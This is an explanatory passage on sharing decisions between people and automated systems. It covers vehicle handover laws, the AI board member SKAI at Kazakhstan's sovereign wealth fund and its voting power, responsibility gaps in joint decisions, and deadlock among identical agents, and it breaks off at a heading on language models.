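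Germany's 2021 law is more precise about who may approve a manoeuvre. Suppose a driverless shuttle is blocked by a broken-down van and could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and send the data needed to assess it. The supervisor can approve the suggestion or leave the shuttle where it is, and can also switch off the automated driving. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay safely stopped or come to a safe stop.

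This comes close to the rule that both must approve, with a stop as the fallback. Either party can block an unusual manoeuvre. That protects people near the shuttle better than a simple right to override would, because it also guards against the supervisor's mistakes. The drawback is delay, and if many vehicles needed approval at once, they could queue as they did in San Francisco.

Other places make different choices:

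| Place | What a person outside the vehicle may do |
|---|---|
| European Union | Request or confirm certain manoeuvres, but not drive |
| Switzerland | Supervise a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes |
| Beijing | Monitor the vehicle and take over the driving if necessary |
| Germany, under a separate trial until 2030 | Drive from a distance, with the legal status of the driver |

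Legal responsibility does not always go to whoever controls the car. In Texas, the automated system counts as the operator while it is driving, but the police generally send the fine to the vehicle's owner or to the company with the permit. In Sweden's trials, the person who switches the system on counts as the driver until it is switched off, even if they are not in the car.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which would cover much more than motorway lane keeping. They are not yet binding. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the main treaty's member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

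A parallel text for countries under a second treaty, including the United States, has no direct legal force. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it.

The new rules contain fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157. They rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the system is safe and monitoring of cars on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations. This allows for many kinds of vehicle, but a reviewer can no longer rely on a single number such as ten seconds and has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence supports the time it allows. By early May 2026, officials had drafted guidance on interpreting the rules and the evidence they require,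 and expected to restructure and refine it for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The engineering standard allows the person who takes over from a Level 3 system to be outside the vehicle, but the UN rules require that person to be inside it. A manufacturer therefore cannot meet the UN rules by having someone in a control room take over instead of the person in the driver's seat. If nobody in the car can take over, the system has to handle the fallback itself.

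### Continuous control or clear handovers

In a handover, control passes entirely from one party to the other. Some researchers prefer continuous shared control, in which the person and the system steer together. The usual method is force feedback. A motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the system has calculated, and the driver can follow or resist. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued for this approach in 2012, partly because the driver can always feel which way the system is steering.

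The wheel adds the driver's force to the motor's, much as the Airbus computers add the two inputs, but because both forces act on the same wheel, the driver notices a disagreement immediately. The forces also need not be equal. If the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of turning force and the driver can easily apply 10, the driver wins any sustained disagreement. The limit on the motor's force therefore determines who has the final say. Raising it to 12 would give the system the final say, even if the manual stayed the same.

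Continuous control keeps the driver's hands on the wheel and avoids the sudden change of a handover. It also helps with small errors. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) compared four versions of steering guidance with ordinary driving, with 32 people in a simulator. All four prevented large departures from the middle of the lane. Continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the middle than guidance that started only once they had drifted half a metre, and drivers were more satisfied with it.

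The researchers also switched the guidance off without warning. Drivers who had received continuous guidance briefly steered worse, while those who had received only occasional guidance did not. Continuous guidance also led to more variation in how much force drivers applied, which suggests they were sometimes working against the system. Because people adapt to the help, the system can leave them less prepared if it fails, even though they keep their hands on the wheel.

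A clear handover has two advantages over force feedback. The driver can do something else while the system drives, which is much of the reason for buying a Level 3 system, and investigators can tell from the car's data whether the driver or the system was in control at any moment. Regulation 157 requires the car to record its exchanges of control with the driver for this purpose. With force feedback, the driver and the system both turn the wheel, so it is harder to tell which of them decided the final steering angle.

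Which method is better depends mainly on whether the driver is supposed to be watching the road. If so, as at Level 2, continuous guidance suits the task and gives the driver a reason to keep hold of the wheel. A driver who is allowed to look away learns nothing from guidance through the wheel, so the car needs to give a clear request and enough time to respond, and to have a fallback that works without the driver. A car can also use both methods in sequence. After a driver takes over at Level 3, the system could keep applying a gentle, gradually weakening force for the half-minute or so in which steering tends to be unsteady. A manufacturer that tried this would have to make sure the driver knew they were now in charge, and test what happens if the guidance fails mid-bend.

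## Giving an automated system a vote on a board or team

A company board usually has time to argue, so its members don't need to take turns being in control, as a driver and an automated driving system do. Each member has one vote and the majority decides. An automated system that joins the board under this rule formally has as much power as any other member. In practice, its influence depends on how many people vote alongside it, how often they split and what happens if they tie. In many countries, company law also requires board members to be people.

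### SKAI joins the board

On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund is a state holding company with $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna as Tokayev Calls for Major Reform*). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

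Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the fund's board, with voting rights, intended to improve the transparency and quality of its governance. SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Its source material includes laws, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

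Past decisions are more useful for finding precedents than for learning good judgement, unless the system also receives information on how each decision turned out. If the board mostly approved what managers proposed, a system that learned from its decisions would tend to approve proposals too. The fund says SKAI has had "appropriate training" but does not describe the training.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes the first meeting SKAI took part in, on 17 October 2025, when the board reviewed the first nine months of the year. SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge and forecast that the fund would far exceed its purchasing plan for the year, which an analyst without a vote could also have done.

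The fund's account of the meeting also shows why someone should check such figures. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. Each producer would normally have at least one contract, so one of the 2024 figures is probably wrong. The error may have come from the press office rather than SKAI.

In January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. BAQ.KZ's Russian-language report *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* quotes him as saying that each meeting dealt with three to seven questions and that SKAI gave an opinion on each question before voting. He said SKAI had voted in favour on practically all of them, as had the other members. Six such meetings would mean 18 to 42 votes.

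The fund's annual report gives a similar account. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held in 2025 after it joined. The fund attributes members' absences to "objective reasons", which does not explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The missed meeting may have taken place between SKAI's election and its debut three weeks later.

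### The regulator's objection

QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether an AI system could be a director. The regulator replied that under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person, meaning a human being, may sit on a board of directors. It added that the rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. QAMS published the reply, which the Russian news agency TASS quoted in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (15 January 2026).

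The regulator also noted that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. QAMS said it had asked the Prosecutor General to assess the appointment too.

The fund nevertheless kept SKAI on its published lists. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists eight members, including SKAI. In a footnote, the fund calls SKAI the first AI system in Central Asia to be part of a board and says that data never leaves the fund's premises. The footnote does not address the regulator's objection. The claim about data also appears to conflict with the launch announcement, which said the system was on Kazakhtelecom's computer.

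Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a board member on its website in late August 2026. On 1 December, the fund got a new chief executive, and President Tokayev gave the government one month to prepare the fund's reforms. Those reforms could change the board, but the priorities Kemelova reports do not settle what happens to SKAI's seat.

The regulator's objection matters most when a vote is close. If a court disregarded SKAI's vote, the result of a unanimous decision would be the same, but a proposal that passed four to three with SKAI's support would be tied. A company that gives an AI system a contested seat should therefore record every result with and without the system's vote, and check that enough people are present for a valid meeting without counting the system.

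### What one vote is worth

A vote changes the result only if the other votes are close enough. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power is the chance that a member's vote changes the result if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

Applying the measure to SKAI requires the number of people voting beside it, which has changed several times. Six people were on the board when SKAI joined, and Fergana News reported seven members, including the system. A seventh person joined on 20 December 2025 but attended none of the three remaining meetings that year, so at most six people voted beside SKAI in 2025.

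That seventh person left in March 2026, which reduced the total to seven again, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reported in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026). Another person joined on 24 April, so the total of eight in KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) consists of seven people and SKAI.

The board decides by simple majority. If a tied proposal fails, the system's vote is worth this much:

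| People voting beside the system | Split at which its vote changes the result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Three for, three against | 20 in 64, or 31% |
| Seven | Four for, three against | 35 in 128, or 27% |
| Eight | Four for, four against | 70 in 256, or 27% |

For example, six people can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 20 of these have exactly three votes in favour. The last row would apply to SKAI only if the board gained another person.

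The percentages are similar, but the system has a different kind of power with six people than with seven. With six, it can help a proposal pass but cannot block one. If the six split evenly, the proposal would fail without the system but passes if the system votes yes. If four of the six support a proposal, it passes even if the system votes no, because the vote is still four to three.

With seven people, the system can block a proposal but cannot rescue one. Adding its vote makes ties possible, and a tied proposal fails. Four people could pass a proposal if the system had no vote, but if it votes no, the result is four to four. If only three people support a proposal, the system's yes also produces a tie. When the seventh person joined SKAI's board in April 2026, SKAI's vote changed from a power to rescue into a power to block, although nobody had altered its rights.

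These results could change if the chair has a casting vote. The annual report mentions only the simple majority and gives no rule for ties, though the fund's charter might. If the chair has a casting vote and seven people vote alongside the system, the system's vote matters only when the people split four to three with the chair in the minority. The chance of such a split is 30 in 128, or 23%. If the system sides with the chair, the vote is tied and the chair's side wins on the casting vote. If it sides with the other four, they win five to three. On a board chaired by the prime minister, the system's vote could let the government's side win decisions it would otherwise have lost.

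All these figures overstate the value of a vote on a board that usually agrees. Suppose each of six people votes yes 95% of the time, still independently. The chance of a three-three split is 20 × 0.95³ × 0.05³, or about 0.2%. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025, and with that many each year, a seventh vote would change a result about once in six years.

A member who always joins the majority never changes a result. If the other members have a majority, that side wins anyway, and if they are tied, there is no majority to join. Ospanov's description of SKAI's votes comes close to this pattern, but the description doesn't show whether SKAI copied the others, reached the same conclusions by itself or faced uncontroversial proposals. To tell these apart, the fund would need to record SKAI's verdicts before anyone else votes and compare them with the other members' votes on proposals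 that divided the board.

SKAI could still have considerable influence through its written opinions. If six directors read its opinion before a vote and adopt it, the vote is unanimous and SKAI has determined the result, even though its own ballot changes nothing. A board can limit this influence by recording directors' provisional views before showing them the system's opinion, as the grant office could with its officials.

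### When two AI teammates outvote a person

Hu, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when AI systems have enough votes to overrule a person. Each participant worked with two AI teammates to design a truss, a framework of connected bars like those that support some bridges. The person and the AIs each had one vote on the next change to the design. The researchers varied whether the AIs agreed with the person or outvoted them, and whether the AIs performed well or badly.

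Participants did not object strongly to being outvoted when the team's choice turned out well. This is an encouraging sign that people might not reject such a team outright. But a company may wait years to learn whether an investment was wise, and the experiment provides little evidence about how directors would feel in the meantime.

Changes in people's self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own, so a person's confidence after being outvoted is a poor guide to whether the team should have chosen their proposal. A team that wants its members to learn when to resist the AI has to compare the rejected proposals with the chosen ones.

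Hu and colleagues also found that even one AI that was often wrong could make the team perform significantly worse. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose three members choose between two options by majority, and their errors are independent. The person and one AI are each right 80% of the time, and the second AI varies:

| How often the second AI is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
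| 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 74% |

A second AI that does no better than a coin toss removes the benefit of voting, since the person alone would also be right 80% of the time. If it does worse than that, the person would do better deciding alone. The weak AI can do this damage without persuading the other members, because its vote decides the outcome whenever the two good members disagree.

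The person's power depends on how similar the two AI systems are. In a team of three, the person's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If the two AI teammates are copies of one model and see the same information, they will usually vote alike, so the person will rarely affect the result and the model will effectively control it, despite the equal votes. SKAI, by contrast, has one vote beside six or seven people, so the experiment is a better guide to small project teams than to SKAI's board.

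### What the system knows and who supplies it

An AI member can also help a team by bringing in information that the others lack. Stasser and Titus showed in 1985 how easily groups of people fail to share such information. They asked groups of students to choose among candidates for a student office. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information, but most chose someone else when the researchers divided it so that no member could see that candidate's full strengths. Members mainly discussed the information they already shared.

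A system given every document could point out what a discussion has missed, but one given only some of them is in the same position as the students, and its confident summary could make matters worse by repeating what everyone already knows. A board should therefore know which documents the system has received for each item. SKAI has the board's records since 2008, more than any recently appointed director is likely to have read. But Ospanov said it does not use the open internet, so it lacks information about a new rival or a fall in the oil price unless someone supplies it.

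At Samruk-Kazyna, the managers whom the board supervises may supply much of the information used by SKAI, the AI system that votes on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses the name SKAI for a wider family of AI assistants, covering areas such as procurement, finance, risk and investments, which the fund plans to combine into one. If managers use that assistant to prepare an investment proposal and a related system then votes on it, both systems may make the same mistake, so the vote would add little checking even though it would look like a second opinion.

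### The argument over AI directors

The regulator's reading of Kazakh law is consistent with company law in several other places. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. So does Germany for both the management board and the supervisory board of a public company. UK law lets a company act as a director of another company as long as at least one director is a natural person, but an AI system is neither a person nor a company.

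In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argues for AI systems that work beside people in a role like that of an independent director. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interests, as directors must for their company. Independent directors are supposed to check the managers, but they often have little time, depend on those managers for information and may know them socially. An AI system could read all the board papers and would have no friendship with the chief executive.

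Opponents doubt that an automated system can owe a duty. Directors generally have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and think before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. An AI might do well on both if the law looks only at conduct, since it can read thousands of pages and has no personal financial interest. But if loyalty means choosing the company's interests over a real temptation, software that merely follows a target is not loyal, however well it performs. Somebody also has to write that target, which is difficult in practice because "the company's interests" could mean this year's profit, its value in twenty years or, at a state fund, the government's plans for industry.

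Liability is a harder problem than duty. Courts make careless directors pay partly to compensate the company and partly to discourage carelessness. Insurance or a contract with the supplier could provide the compensation. But a system has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit has to deter whoever builds or runs it. That may distort the system's votes. If the supplier must pay when an approved project fails, but pays nothing when the board rejects a good one, it has an incentive to tune the system to vote no. On a board with seven people, a no vote is the one that can change a result. The larger question of who should answer for a joint vote also arises when only people vote.

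The weakest argument for SKAI is that it is independent. SKAI has no social ties, but almost everything it depends on belongs to the people it is supposed to help supervise. The government is the fund's sole shareholder, and according to Ospanov, a government ministry owns the underlying language model. One of the fund's companies owns the computer. The fund introduced SKAI as an independent member, but in its own reporting for 2025 it counts only four independent directors, all of them people.

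The fund's rules bar members from voting when they have a conflict of interest. If the board were deciding whether to sell part of Kazakhtelecom, a director who worked for that company would have to declare the connection and stay out of the vote. SKAI runs on Kazakhtelecom's computer, but the rule gives no obvious way to tell whether that is a conflict. Whoever settled that question would also be deciding whether SKAI may vote.

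The fund says SKAI reduces the influence of "the human factor". It may avoid some human weaknesses, such as tiredness or deference to the chair, but people still choose its documents and instructions and word each question. An engineer who updates the model can also change how it votes partway through a director's term, which lasts up to three years, so the shareholder may end up with a different version from the one it elected. A board that accepts an AI member should treat a major update like a new appointment and ask the shareholder to approve it.

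Independence matters particularly at this fund. Kemelova reports that in December 2026 President Tokayev criticised the fund for writing its own procurement rules, doing the buying and overseeing compliance, which he called a clear conflict of interest. Kazpravda.kz's *Советы директоров портфельных компаний превратились в синекуру* reports that he also said the boards of the fund's portfolio companies, though not the fund's own board, had become sinecures. SKAI's first contribution to the board was a report on procurement. If its figures come from the fund's own records, SKAI can add them up faster but cannot provide the outside check that Tokayev found missing.

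### A seat without a vote

A company can avoid much of the legal problem by making the system an observer, which receives the board papers and provides advice but does not vote. An observer is not a director, so the rule that directors must be natural persons does not apply. IHC, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer in 2024.

On a board that rarely splits, an automated system that only observes can contribute nearly as much as one that votes. It can find an old decision, or point out a doubtful forecast or a missing cost. Because it adds no vote, a board of seven people keeps seven votes rather than eight, which could tie. It cannot pass or block a proposal in a close vote, but a dispute over whether a vote was valid would do the most harm in those decisions.

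An automated system can have power over a board's decisions without having a vote. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. Hong Kong law did not recognise the program as a director, and the firm treated it as an observer. But the firm said it would not invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported doing so. By that account, VITAL could block any investment. SKAI's vote, by comparison, may never have changed a decision.

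The rules for an automated observer should specify what happens when the directors disagree with it. If they only have to hear its recommendation, it is an adviser. If they must give written reasons for rejecting the recommendation, it has somewhat more influence, because agreeing takes less work. If they cannot proceed without its approval, it has a veto, and the company should scrutinize it as closely as anyone else with a veto.

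While the system has only an observer's seat, the board can also find out with little effort how much difference a vote would make. Before each meeting, the system can submit a sealed verdict on every proposal, which the company secretary opens after the directors have voted. With seven directors, the secretary would look for proposals that passed four to three and that the system rejected, since only those results would have changed. If there are none among a year's 79 decisions, a vote would have made no difference that year. If there are several, the board can follow those projects to see whether the system was right.

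## Making sure someone answers for a joint decision

If a board of seven approves a disastrous investment by six votes to one, each of the six can point out that it would have gone ahead without their vote. An official who shares decisions with an automated system can often say the same. This creates a responsibility gap, because no single party could have prevented the outcome. Philosophers also use the term when whoever caused a harm cannot bear responsibility at all, as with a small child or, on many views, a machine. A joint decision by an official and a scoring system can have both problems.

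### The two-key rule

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Under the strict test they derive from it, a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

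One example is the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the president can authorise a launch. Two officers at the site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.

If the missiles are launched, the president and both officers are responsible, because the president could have withheld the order and each officer could have left their key alone. If the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, even if the country is under attack and ought to have responded, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. If the president had given the order, an officer might have refused it, and if one officer had obeyed, the other might not have.

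That seems too lenient if one officer refused while the other was ready to turn the key. Under a weaker test, a party is responsible if the outcome would have changed had that party acted differently and everyone else acted the same. The lone refuser is then responsible, but if both officers refuse, neither is. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also considers what would have happened had a party acted differently, and allocates responsibility partly by what each party was capable of.

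### Why closing every gap requires a decisive party

Naumov and Tao's main theorem covers yes-or-no decision processes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Such a process has no responsibility gap exactly when every path through it reaches a point where one party can guarantee either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because the earlier steps in effect choose who will decide.

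One half of the proof is that a party able to secure either a yes or a no could have prevented whichever one happened.

For the other half, suppose that some path through the grant office's process never reaches such a point. If nobody can secure a result at any moment on that path, nobody could have prevented the result at its end, so there is a gap. Otherwise, there is a first moment when someone can secure a result. Suppose the official can then secure a refusal but not a grant. Nobody else can secure a grant either, because the official could block it. If the official acts to secure a refusal, the others can act so that the official never gains the power to secure a grant. The application can therefore end in a refusal that nobody could have turned into a grant at any stage, which is also a gap.

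Someone who delegates a decision is still responsible for it. Naumov and Tao describe a university dean who can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can secure a result alone, but the dean could have secured either result by deciding the question directly, so the dean is responsible even for what the committee decides. A head of the grant office who can either decide a file or hand it to the system is in the same position.

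The theorem does not extend to three outcomes. Suppose the office can award a full grant, half a grant or nothing, and the system strikes out one option before the official picks from the other two. The official can avoid any particular result and is therefore responsible for whichever one occurs, but neither party can guarantee whichever of the three it chooses.

Responsibility also depends on whether people know what others have done. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob draws one without seeing which is which. If he draws the bad one, he could have prevented that by drawing the other, so the basic test holds him responsible for his bad luck. Naumov and Tao therefore add the requirement that a responsible party must have known how to prevent the outcome.

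With this addition, a process still has no gap if every path includes someone who knows how to secure either result, but this condition is no longer necessary. Some processes without gaps have only a party who knows how to secure one result and has an action that would secure the other, without knowing which action that is. Every process without gaps has a party with at least this much knowledge and control on each path, but a process that meets this condition can still have a gap.

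An official whose screen offers "confirm" and "reverse" but hides the system's verdict is in Bob's position, because Bob had no way to look. The comparison doesn't extend to an official who could have opened the file but chose not to.

### Gaps in the grant office

The table applies the strict test to the office's 1,000 applications, assuming that the official and the system vote at the same time unless the system only advises.

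| Rule | Who could have prevented a grant | Who could have prevented a refusal | Decisions nobody could have prevented alone | Mistakes among those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Either of them | Nobody | 700 | 112 |
| Either may approve | Nobody | Either of them | 560 | 168 |
| The system advises and the official decides | The official | The official | 0 | 0 |
| An arbiter breaks ties | The arbiter, if the two disagreed | The arbiter, if the two disagreed | 740 | 20 |

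When an arbiter breaks ties between an official and an automated system, a responsibility gap arises whenever the two agree. If the official had voted the other way, the case would only have gone to the arbiter, who might have reached the same result. Naumov and Tao make this point about a US Senate reduced to two members, with the vice president breaking ties.

The design with an arbiter has the largest gap, but few mistakes fall within it. Letting the official decide everything closes the gap, but the office makes 67 more errors than with the 95%-accurate arbiter described earlier.

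Deciding in turn can make a gap smaller. If both must approve and the system goes first, the official can approve or refuse each of the 440 files it passes on. The gap then shrinks from 700 refusals to the 560 made by the system.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that changing the order does not always close the gap. Their example is clemency for prisoners, which in many US states needs the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency by itself either, so by the strict test nobody is responsible for the refusal.

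Most people would still say that the board was responsible, since its refusal settled the matter. A definition in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) fits this intuition. A party is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if it could secure that outcome from the start, kept that power throughout and took the step that ruled out every alternative. Shi applies this definition to the 2014 clemency request for Barry Beach, whom Montana had sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder. Under the state's procedure at the time, the board would be responsible if it refused clemency, and the governor would be responsible for a refusal after the board had approved the request.

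By this definition, the scoring system sees to its 560 refusals. The city cannot usefully blame software, but Jiang and Naumov suggest responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now.

Shi also considers responsibility for leaving nobody responsible. The board could have sent the case to the governor, who would then have answered for any refusal. Shi proves that no gap remains if we count enough levels of this kind. A gap under the strict test therefore depends partly on the definition of responsibility and does not prove that nobody deserves blame.

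The six directors are a harder case, since none of them alone could have prevented the investment or secured it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give a similar example in which three people vote by ballot to kill a cat. Most of us would blame all three, because each could have voted to spare it. Under this "best-effort" test, people are to blame if they didn't do what they could, even if it might not have been enough. A director who voted for a reckless investment therefore cannot avoid blame by pointing to the other five votes.

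### When several parties answer together

Sometimes several parties could each have prevented an outcome, which is the opposite of a gap. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, worry that each will then blame the others. For example, if the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made the bill law. They prove that when two parties act in turn and see each other's moves, such overlaps can be avoided only if one of them can secure any outcome from the start.

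Mohsen and Naumov treat the same overlap as protection. Their standard, peer oversight, requires at least a chosen number of parties to be responsible for every harmful outcome. The two-key rule does well by this standard because any of three people can stop a launch. But the designer has to say which outcomes are harmful. If the official and the system must both approve a payment, either can stop a wrongful one, but no one has the power to prevent a wrongful refusal, which matters more to a family with a leaking roof.

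The law can also hold several parties responsible for one decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the American rules with the example of a $100,000 injury. Suppose a court finds the victim 1% at fault, one company 1% and a second company 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from either company. Under proportionate liability, the first company owes only $1,000, so the victim bears the loss if the second cannot pay. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault proportionately between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems in certain discrimination claims.

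An AI system is not a legal person, so a court must assign fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% of them put some blame on the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Institutions therefore should not assume that people will shift an AI's share of the blame to the organisation that deployed it.

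The simplest way to close the grant office's gap is to treat the city as one party. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories, each of which must dump its waste in one of two lakes. Two loads in the same lake kill the fish. No factory acting alone can guarantee that all the fish survive, but a company that controls the last two can always choose safely. Similarly, the city employs the official and controls the system, so it could have secured either result on any application.

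This may be enough for a refused family, who probably care more about an apology and a new roof than about which employee made the mistake, but it may do less to prevent the next mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers technology for managing crises, cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between having nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision and nobody in a position to prevent harm. A city can pay compensation and publish an explanation even if no one there could have stopped the refusal.

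### The moral crumple zone

Under the strict test, someone can also be to blame despite having had little real chance to help. An official who may overrule every verdict is responsible for all 1,000 decisions, whether they had an hour or ten seconds for each file. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes control-room staff whose alarm system is so much better than their judgment that they should always follow it. The paper puts their causal contribution at zero, though the law may still hold them fully responsible.

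*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A person with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Their control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank they relied on instead was a misleading guide. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

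In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). *What's my role?* (2024) considers the driver blameworthy for not watching the road properly, but also notes that Uber had failed to monitor the driver's attention. Both the driver and the company could have prevented the death, so the problem was how blame fell among those who could have acted, not a responsibility gap.

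Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because they could hardly have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only slowly, after investigators had found it.

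Elish writes about public blame in a few famous cases, so her work does not establish how common the pattern is. Experimental results are mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed drivers even though automation limited their ability to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both made errors, and another that found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that operators may also end up liable because the person nearest to the machine is often the easiest to sue.

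### Naming who could have stopped each outcome

Before adopting a process, a designer can list every way it can end, including lapses and delays, and write beside each the name of someone who could have stopped it. Here is the list for the grant office if both must approve and the system goes first:

| Outcome | Who could have stopped it | What the office still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The official | Whether the official had time to check the file |
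| Refusal by the official | The official | Whether the official had the facts they needed |
| Refusal by the system | Nobody | Who may reopen the file |
| Application lapses before anyone decides | Nobody, unless the rules let someone extend the deadline | Who watches the deadline |

Whoever is named as answerable for a decision should be a person or an organisation, since an automated system cannot explain the decision to a family or pay for a roof. The designer should then ask what that person would have seen and how long they would have had to act, and later check the answers by testing whether the person has a real share in the decision.

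Suppose the office fills the third row by letting the official reopen any of the system's 560 refusals. If the official has time to read only 50 of them, this closes the gap only on paper and mostly creates a moral crumple zone. The office should then record that the official is answerable for the 50 files they read, and that the head of the office, who sets staffing levels, is answerable for the other 510.

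## Preventing deadlock and shared error among equal automated agents

An office without enough staff to read 560 refusals might have several automated agents check one another instead. If the agents run the same software and have the same powers, they can get stuck waiting for each other. They can also all make the same mistake, so none of them flags it.

### How identical agents get stuck

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which grew out of an exam question that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. Suppose they all follow the same instructions: pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, eat, and put both down.

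1. All five pick up their left forks at once. Nobody gets in anyone's way, because each fork is on the left of only one philosopher.
2. Each reaches for the right fork and finds that a neighbour has it.
3. Each waits for that neighbour to finish eating, but nobody can start.

This deadlock arises because each philosopher holds something that another needs, not because they disagree, as voters do in a tied vote. The grant office would have the same problem if one agent locked a household's file and waited for access to the repair budget, while another locked the budget and waited for the file.

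If the philosophers instead put down the left fork whenever the right one is taken, wait a minute and try again, all five pick up and put down their forks in step forever. This is a livelock, in which agents keep giving way to each other and none of them gets anything done. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side are in a brief livelock. An alarm triggered by idle agents would catch a deadlock but miss a livelock, so counting finished work is safer.

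Lehmann and Rabin proved in 1981 that the problem has no deterministic solution if the philosophers all follow the same instructions, start in the same state and have no central coordinator or shared memory. If they act in turn around the table, one small action each, they all do the same thing in the first round. If that means touching a fork, they all touch the left one or all touch the right one, so nobody's action changes what the next philosopher finds. They therefore end the round in the same state as each other, and the same is true of every later round. If one of them ever ended a round with two forks, all five would have two, which is impossible because there are only five forks. Treating the philosophers equally prevents a result, much as it does with two equal yes-or-no votes.

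In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to pick up first. A philosopher who then finds the second fork taken puts down the first and tosses again. If all five toss at once, the chance that they all choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. In every other case, at least one fork stays free after the first grab, and a philosopher who already holds one can take it and eat. The chance of three failed rounds in a row is 1 in 4,096. With probability 1, somebody eventually eats, but a particular philosopher could still go hungry. Lehmann and Rabin gave a second version that prevents this too.

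### Language models at the dining table

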